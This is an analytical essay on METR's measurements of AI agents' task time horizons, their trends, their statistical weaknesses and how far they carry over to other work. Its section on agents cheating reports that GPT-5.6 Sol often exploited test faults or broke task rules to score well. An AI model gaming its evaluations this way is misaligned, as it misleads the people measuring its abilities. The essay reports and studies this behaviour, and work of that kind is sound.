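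Part of the apparent speed-up may also come from measuring difficulty by how long tasks take humans. From GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew twelvefold in nine months, from 5 minutes to an hour. Most of that growth was in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer, so it took less improvement than a twelvefold rise would suggest. But the horizon grew twelvefold again from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, from 1 hour to about 12, in just under a year. Difficulty in that range rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the easy range may explain some of the burst in 2024 but not why growth stayed fast afterwards.

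### Training on tasks that a program can check

METR observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. Training agents to do this better could lengthen the time horizon a lot without teaching them many new facts.

From late 2024, developers greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can score the attempts, as it can for much of programming and mathematics. Most of METR's tasks can also be scored this way.

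Some forecasters therefore expected the fast growth to be temporary. A developer could multiply the computing used for reinforcement learning by ten at little cost while it was a small part of the computing budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. These forecasters expected doubling times to start moving back towards seven months in 2026 or 2027.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for the idea that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up. It found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools and is less like recent training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

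The timing of the growth fits less well. Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might lead to very fast progress in 2025. By August, after several large training runs, progress was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. The slowdown that forecasters expected had not arrived by November 2026 either. Reinforcement learning may have had more room to grow than they thought, or another cause may have begun to drive the growth instead.

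### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, better models will lead to the next ones sooner, and growth could keep accelerating. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

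METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible reasons for the lower ratio: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

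A lasting increase in speed is also hard to tell apart from a single large jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate, could explain the results for public models alone. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits quite well. Progress would still have sped up in that case, but by less than the headline figure.

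METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. Outsiders have little means of checking this. The published scores can show that progress became faster but not why, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

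In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Cotra had no part in the assessment and did not see the unpublished evidence. Progress comes from more training computation and better methods. If each used to contribute half and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because ½ + (½ × 3) = 2.

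Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If these matter equally, as Cotra assumes, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that rate without extra computation would then take nine times as much labour, but only about five times as much if labour mattered twice as much as computation. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

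AI research assistance cannot be the main reason horizons started growing faster, because that change came by 2024 and METR dates the speed-up at Anthropic to late 2025. The latest horizons also do not clearly show the Anthropic speed-up. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the doubling time should have fallen from about 131 days to about 65, but the figure for November 2026 is about 110. This does not refute METR's finding, because other developers may have sped up less, a benchmark index need not move in step with a measure in hours, and METR has few reliable horizons for models released in 2026.

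### How forecasts have turned out

Time horizons have grown faster than the long-run trend predicted. Extending that trend from o1, as Kwa and colleagues did in an example, gives a horizon of about 2.5 hours in February 2026 and five hours in September 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by February, and even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is about twice the forecast. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, is eight times the September forecast.

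In the same example, the time horizon would reach a working month in autumn 2029. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a range of 2027 to 2031 for month-long tasks. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, any doubling time from 3.6 months to 207 days would bring month-long tasks within reach in 2027, at the early end of that range.

Some forecasts predicted faster growth than occurred. Greenblatt had considered an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, but no model reached it until Opus 4.6, about six months later. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, included a curve of accelerating growth. A reader of tdo's post noted that this curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes.

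By contrast, forecasts underestimated the speed of AI research. Mowshowitz considers the doubled pace at Anthropic several months ahead of what *AI 2027* predicted. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.5's horizon was then five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end, but Cotra went higher because growth might have become faster. METR then measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by December, and guessed a horizon of over 100 hours.

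The time horizon that METR found in November, a working week, is at the upper end of the January range and less than half of the March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks and the year was not over. It suggests that Cotra was right to think the January forecast was too low, but that she overcorrected in response to one new model.

These forecasts all concern the kind of task METR uses. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are more than 30 times as long as those Naam calculates from the companies' data.

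## How far the measurements can be trusted

METR's horizons for recent models depend heavily on choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example because it had the longest measured horizon in March 2026 and so was closest to the limit of METR's tasks. That month, METR recalculated its 50% horizon in several ways:

| Change to the calculation | 50% time horizon |
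|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Assume that it passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only private tasks and correct the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these figures lie within METR's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside it. Most of the variations METR tried shortened recent models' 50% horizons, but METR did not test every source of error, and at least one untested source works in the opposite direction.

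### Too few long tasks

To estimate an agent's 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks that the agent usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. It has few tasks that the best models of 2026 usually fail. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. As a result, the horizon estimate for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a wide interval, from 8.5 to 55 hours. The model's many successes on shorter tasks support the lower end, but few failures constrain the upper end. When the bootstrap resamples the tasks, some samples contain hardly any that the model failed, and these produce very long horizons.

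METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results. Running the same tasks more often would not help much, because an agent usually gets the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happens on 83% of tasks, whereas the type of curve METR uses would predict about 60% if repeated runs were independent.

The human times for most of the long tasks are also estimates, and their errors do not simply average out. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person four hours, but the estimates range from one hour to 16. The tasks with 16-hour estimates are then among the longest in the collection, and an agent that solves them gets credit for 16 hours of work. METR therefore thinks that most of its longest tasks are shorter than recorded, which makes the strongest models' 50% horizons too long.

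METR tried two corrections for this. The first counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons still came out above eight hours, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths cannot explain them.

For the second correction, METR added more random errors to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without errors. This gave the figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. The method is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as the data already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. METR cannot rule out that removing the existing errors would reduce the horizon by anything from zero to 60%.

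For models before Opus 4.5, the second correction made little difference to the 50% horizon. If that correction is roughly right, errors in the human times have made recent growth look faster than it was.

### The people behind the human times

Most of the people METR hired had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would still be faster. If METR used their times instead, every task would count as shorter and every model's horizon would shrink. METR thinks that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

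METR's decision to leave out failed attempts has the opposite effect, because it can make tasks look shorter than they are. If one person finishes a task in three hours and another gives up after six, METR records three hours, although the second attempt suggests that the task can take more than six. Statisticians have methods for using this kind of partial information, called survival analysis.

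When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account in November 2026, horizons rose by 28 to 47%, which would lengthen a 12-hour horizon to roughly 15 to 18 hours. Doubling times barely changed. The reanalysis also treated the human times as uncertain instead of exact, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

However, counting every failure could overcorrect, because someone without the right expertise may give up after six hours on a task that a qualified person could finish in two. The right adjustment is unclear, but it could offset much of the reduction from correcting errors in the estimated times. METR's published horizons are therefore not necessarily all too long.

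ErnestScribbler could not test for one other bias. If more skilled people tended to take the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short compared with its times for easy ones. This would shorten recent models' horizons more than older models', so the true growth would be faster than METR's figures show. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

People failed many of the long tasks, so a fixed 50% standard may also be too strict. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with people at each task length instead. If people complete 30% of tasks of a certain length, an agent that also completes 30% has matched them, even though its 50% horizon is shorter than those tasks. The post estimates that agents will reach human level on this measure in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

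METR gives the human success rates little weight because of problems with its pay scheme. The post argues that the human data, though imperfect, are still a better guide than a fixed success rate.

### Fitting a curve to passes and fails

In METR's original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take people one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. METR had only six tasks of two to four hours, and the model failed all of them, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

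Failures on easy tasks can distort the result. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so if a strong model fails a few of them, the curve has to become shallower to fit. It then reaches 80% success at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one.

METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results to show the model passing every task under 15 minutes. The changed results were better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

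The penalty on steep slopes that METR removed in March 2026 had a similar effect. It made recent models' 50% horizons too long and tended to make weak models' horizons too short, so it exaggerated both the latest horizons and their growth over time.

METR also tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the other families. The most accurate method was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each.

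Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are too long by an order of magnitude. Moss's statistical model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. An agent might have an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task but complete fewer than 80% of all one-hour tasks, because some are much harder than the typical one. The distinction is real, but METR fits its curve to the results of easy and hard tasks together, so the curve's slope should already reflect much of this variation in difficulty.

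The exponential trend does not depend on the logistic formula, since it still appears when straight lines replace the logistic curves, although the uncertainty becomes huge. METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly across a logarithmic scale of length, and the share that the best models can do has risen at a fairly steady rate, so the length of task they can complete doubles at a steady rate. The trend therefore depends more on using a logarithmic scale for human time, which treats the step from one minute to two as equal to the step from one hour to two.

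### When a tenfold rise is a small advance

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, so a graph of difficulty against the logarithm of human time is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The spline could be steep in some places and flat in others, but could never fall. They used the same spline for all 26 models in METR's data.

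Two versions of this method were tested by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results for each group from the other four. Both versions scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. The more detailed version also estimated a separate difficulty for each task and allowed for similarities between related tasks.

The spline is nearly straight, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A model that is just good enough for two-minute tasks is therefore almost good enough for 30-minute ones. METR's chart shows every tenfold rise as the same vertical distance, so equal rises on the chart do not always represent equal progress.

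This mainly affects older models. The estimates improved most for models with METR horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the different methods produce nearly the same curves.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, and they suggest that METR's method may still be measuring ability even where its estimates in minutes are wrong. The more detailed version of their own method gives each model an ability score, which they can plot without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do.

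Their analysis includes no task longer than 30 hours, so it cannot show how large an advance going from a 5-hour to a 50-hour horizon would be. They see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate as tasks get longer. If day-long and week-long tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, horizons could jump to a week with little improvement in the models. If difficulty rose more steeply, growth in horizons could slow even while the models kept improving just as fast.

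### Training towards the test

METR keeps most of its tasks private, but the paper on HCAST describes the topic of each task. Only 14 tasks in the original collection took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for much of 2025. Many of the HCAST tasks around that length are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A developer could write or buy similar tasks and train a model on them, and one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen the model's horizon. Developers could do this without intending to influence METR's results, because they have commercial reasons to improve the same skills.

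METR can more easily check whether a model has an advantage on the public tasks. These make up 34 of the 228, including all five from RE-Bench, and each comes with a request not to train on it. When METR used only the private tasks, most 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%.

The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5's success rates were between 0 and 50%, while Opus 4.6's were between 86 and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, such as a program's speed, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this kind. METR therefore suspects that the successes are genuine and that the horizon changed so much because a few tasks can strongly affect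 it.

This check would not detect training on similar tasks, which could raise scores on private tasks too. METR accepts that this is hard to avoid. Developers can train on any task that a program can score, so a test that never overstated real-world performance would have to be more realistic than their training tasks.

Other benchmarks show similar growth, which gives METR's trend some support, but how much is disputed. In a reply to readers at Transformer, a publication about AI, one critic of METR's graph argues that the other benchmarks share its weaknesses, since many rely on guessed human times and developers tune their models for them too. If the critic is right, the benchmarks could agree partly because they have the same errors.

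### When an agent cheats

An agent can also get a high score by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the rules of the task. METR calls this cheating and normally counts it as a failure. For most models this choice has not prevented METR from publishing a figure, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it made the result almost meaningless. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. It calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

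| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, whether it counts the runs in which the agent cheated as failures, counts them as successes or leaves them out. Counting them as failures may make the horizon too short, because the agent might have been able to do the task properly. Counting them as successes gives the agent credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out means METR has no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating the horizon. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

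The 11.3-hour figure could also be too long, because any run in which the model cheated without METR noticing still counts as a success. METR adds that how often cheating occurs can depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, as well as on the model. A different set-up might therefore give a different horizon even if the model's abilities were the same.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model when the direct measurement fails. But the conclusion partly assumes that the trend continued, so it is not independent evidence for the trend.

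OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of the test before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result of their review. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The trend is firmer than any single figure

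The upward direction of the trend is the most reliable result. METR's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6, made with private tasks, corrected human times and a slightly different curve, is 5 hours 9 minutes. That is still about 88 times GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes. Errors in the human times, the choice of curve and the use of public tasks could account for only a small part of that difference.

The rough long-run pace is also fairly certain. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length should not change the doubling time much. The recent pace is less certain because it depends more on tasks with estimated times.

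Large differences between models are more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a set of mathematical programming problems to compare METR's logistic curve with one in which success declines exponentially with the time a problem takes humans. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats these horizons as summaries of performance on one benchmark, which depend on its tasks and on the choice of human times. Small differences mean much less, and METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

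A single measurement of a long horizon is the least reliable kind of result. METR's longer tasks extended the range of its measurements in November 2026, but most of the new human completion times are estimates. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure". The horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that agents can now complete some well-specified tasks that take people days, but weak evidence that the true horizon is 40 hours rather than 20 or 80.

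## Whether the results carry over to other kinds of work

The evidence so far comes mostly from well-specified software tasks. Other work may cover a different subject, have a vaguer goal, depend on knowing a particular project, or need a person to judge the result. Any of these differences could shorten agents' time horizons, slow their growth, or both. If the horizon for some kind of work is 50 times shorter than for programming, but both horizons double every four months, that work stays just under two years behind. If its horizon doubles more slowly, it falls further behind every year.

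### Other subjects

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons for other subjects from nine existing benchmarks. It chose benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some information about how long the tasks take people.

Many benchmarks publish only one overall score per agent, which is too little to work out both the horizon and the slope of the curve. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its original tasks and found the horizon at which the curve would match the agent's score. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes and half take 100, and an agent solves 75% of them. With METR's usual slope, the agent's horizon would be about 150 minutes. If the true slope were twice as steep, it would be about 105 minutes. When METR tried this shortcut on its own tasks, the results were within a factor of two of the full calculation, and usually within 25%.

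| Kind of task | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, maths and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving, with Tesla's software | different method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful figure | |

METR found no subject in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but exponential growth can still be slow. At the pace of Tesla's self-driving software, a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years, compared with just over a year at a doubling time of four months. Driving was also the only case in which METR used results from outside a benchmark. Its slower pace is a reason not to assume that the benchmark pace applies everywhere, although one case isn't enough to conclude that progress is generally slower in the real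 world.

Computer use shows that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI across different kinds of work. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple desktop computer tasks, people take a median of about 112 seconds and succeed about 73% of the time. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* notes that the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%, although AI could already find information quickly in texts that would take most people days to read. OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. That may not explain the similar gap between people and AI on WebArena, where agents can use a web page's underlying structure instead of a picture of the screen.

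These figures are now old. The best computer-use horizon in March 2025 was roughly two minutes. If it kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about an hour by November 2026.

A time horizon makes little sense for some tasks, such as answering questions about videos. A question may depend on only a few moments of a video, so answering it need not take more steps when the video is longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR also ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant parts of each video, and the length of those parts made little or no difference to its accuracy.

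METR's choice of benchmarks probably makes progress look more uniform than it is. Benchmarks are nearly always easy to run and score, so developers can readily train models to do better on them. People may also tend to create benchmarks in subjects where they expect progress soon. METR points out that these benchmarks barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

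### Messy tasks

Even within software, test tasks are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended goals and value judgements. Their tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake is rarely disastrous.

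To study the effect of such differences, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, and scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on them. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15.

Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the collection, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and noticed that agents struggled most when they had no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information themselves.

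No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this should have been METR's main result, because Kwa and colleagues accept that messier tasks are closer to real work. Witkin thinks METR's graph became famous partly because it showed something more impressive.

One reader replied that the graph attracts attention because it shows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and that the exact values hardly matter. Another argued that critics should predict specifically where the trend will fail. Some had predicted that it would not extend beyond software, and this reader thought METR's study of other subjects had probably proved them wrong.

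Witkin is right that the headline figure needs a warning about how tidy the tasks are, but the 30% success rate would be a poor replacement. It covers models only up to early 2025, and a success rate on tasks of mixed lengths depends heavily on how many of them are long. The messier half of the tasks also doesn't represent ordinary work well, since the whole collection averages only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness.

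The low average also weakens METR's defence, because similar progress on slightly messy and very tidy tasks is weak evidence about progress on tasks that would score 12. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks agents would have to do to automate a software engineer's job. There is some newer evidence of such a slowdown. Naam calculates that the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

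Nobody has identified which features of messy work matter most. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's records of ag
runs to test several explanations for why agents are much better at some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any of them, but attributed this mainly to limits of the data and method.

### Knowing the project already

The people METR timed were new to the projects they worked on. Kwa and colleagues measured how much this matters using a small set of changes to METR's own code, which models could not have seen in training. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

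At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR therefore warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's everyday work.

Witkin goes further and says the human times are badly inflated. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit their answer. METR also paid people by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so Witkin argues that most had a financial reason to go slowly.

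Whether the times are too long depends partly on what they are used for. A newcomer's time is a fair comparison for measuring an agent's ability, because the agent also starts without knowing the project. But an employer deciding whether an agent could replace an experienced employee needs the maintainer's time.

The ratio of 5 to 18 may not apply to longer tasks. Suppose a newcomer needs three hours to understand the code and then works as fast as a maintainer. A 20-minute repair would take the newcomer ten times as long as the maintainer, but a 40-hour project would take only 7.5% longer. In that case, measuring tasks by the maintainer's time would shorten weak models' horizons more than strong models', so horizons would appear to grow faster.

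Witkin expects the opposite, because a specialist might finish a long task in a fraction of the time but can't save much time on a very short one. METR would then have exaggerated the growth in horizons.

A comparison with SWE-bench Verified gives some support to the first view. Its task lengths are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code. Horizons based on these estimates doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may fall furthest short of contractors' times on the easier tasks, which would happen if learning the code added the same amount of time to every task. But estimates are weaker evidence than measured times, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. Timing maintainers and newcomers on both short and long tasks would be a better test.

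### Passing the tests and being good enough

Software tests check only the behaviour someone thought to test. A maintainer reviewing the same code may also ask whether it is readable, has its own tests and documentation, and will be easy to change later. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole rather than using an automatic score.

Even a moderate rejection rate can shorten a horizon considerably. The agent in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If maintainers accept 70% of its passing work at every task length, it must pass the tests about 71% of the time to get half of all its work accepted. Its curve reaches that pass rate at tasks of about 41 minutes, so its 50% horizon falls from two hours to 41 minutes. If maintainers accepted only half of its passing work, it would have no 50% horizon,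 because it would have to pass every time and its curve never reaches 100%.

Reviewers probably accept work on shorter tasks more often, because a small repair gives them less to object to. A rejected change can still be useful. If it needs only ten minutes of tidying, the agent may have done most of a two-hour job, though it has not completed the job alone. Automatic tests sometimes reject good work, so human review can raise an agent's score as well as lower it, but METR found a clear drop overall.

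### Tests of judgement

METR has recently put more weight on tasks without one right answer. Its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, but METR also ran a few tests of its own. In one test, Sunlight, an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), tests conceptual reasoning.

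Newsroom America, drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of METR's own work and would be part of automating AI research. METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

According to the same account, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with models having produced nothing that METR would want to run, but both could be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough to use. Models would then have improved noticeably in a year without yet producing a usable design. How bad this result is also depends on how often people's designs would pass, since researchers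 discard many of their own ideas.

In the second test, probably LMCA, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. LMCA contains more than a thousand arguments from decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Judging an argument is a narrower skill than producing a good one. A model can do it in a single answer, so the weakness can't simply come from agents losing their way during a long run.

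Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Kapoor also said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

### Whether quick checking explains the gap

The usual explanation for the weakness in judgement is that reinforcement learning works best when results can be checked quickly, which is rarely possible in work of this kind. A researcher who chooses a new direction may not find out for months whether the choice was good, and even then may not know why. Developers therefore have far less to train models on. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up it found may not extend to work that is harder to check.

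Quick checking alone is not enough to make agents good at a task, though. Programs can also score computer-use tasks, but in 2025 agents were far worse at them than at programming. Something else, such as weak vision or poor tools, must have held them back. Some tasks that are easy to check at the end also require a lot of judgement along the way. In the Navier–Stokes search, for example, agents had to choose between unfinished ideas before they had a proof that Lean could check. Training on final results can apparently teach some of this judgement, at least in mathematics.

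Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd sees rapid progress on nearly all tasks called unverifiable, and thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on them. Conceptual reasoning, creative writing and a feel for good research may be improving more slowly than average, but probably still fast. Todd thinks ease of checking is a matter of degree. Training on tasks that take longer to check still works but is slower, and what models learn from easily checked tasks partly carries over to the rest.

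Todd and the people who stress the gap could both be right about current models. They disagree about what happens next, which depends on how much progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that need judgement. If scores on judgement tests rose as fast as time horizons while developers still trained mainly on checkable tasks, then the lack of quick checks would not be much of an obstacle. If horizons kept doubling and judgement barely improved, that would support the usual explanation that the lack of quick checks holds models back. Comparing tasks that are equally long and equally hard for people, and differ only in how quickly someone can check the result, would give more convincing evidence.

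The change from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" slightly favours Todd's view. But a few grades on one kind of task are far too few to calculate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The difficulty of checking these tasks makes them hard to measure as well as hard to train on, because an expert has to spend time grading each result and experts may disagree about the score.

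## Whether tasks become automatable gradually or suddenly

Longer time horizons could make tasks automatable gradually or suddenly, depending on how steeply an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. On a curve about as steep as METR's, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 12% of ten-hour tasks. If its horizon grew a hundredfold, it would complete 88% of them. On a much gentler curve, the same growth might raise its success rate on ten-hour tasks only from 43% to 57%.

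When the curve is steep, agents go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at one band of task lengths after another, which *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls "crashing waves". When the curve is gentle, agents improve little by little at short and long tasks together, which the paper calls "rising tides". The researchers think METR's results resemble crashing waves, but that most text-based work is more like a rising tide.

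### Sixty thousand ratings by experienced workers

Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks that make up each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer. One example is preparing three restaurant bills after the till has broken down, which takes a person about five minutes. Designing a nine-month programme to train future managers at a manufacturing firm, another example, takes about a week.

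The study used 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each model answered in a single response of at most 700 words. For each example, people with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated answers from five models, without knowing that AI had written them. They also estimated how long the task would take a person.

The ratings ran from 1 (start again from scratch) to 9 (superior quality). A 7 meant a manager would find the answer minimally sufficient without edits, and an 8 meant average quality for a human worker. The analysis covers 60,845 ratings of answers to examples from 6,648 tasks. The median task took 2 hours 45 minutes.

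About 50% of the answers scored at least 8, and 60% scored at least 7. These averages include some small, old models. The best models of each period improved from about 60% to 70% on 1.5-hour tasks between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Newer models had about the same advantage over older ones at every task length, a pattern Mertens and colleagues call a rising tide, but larger models were ahead of smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

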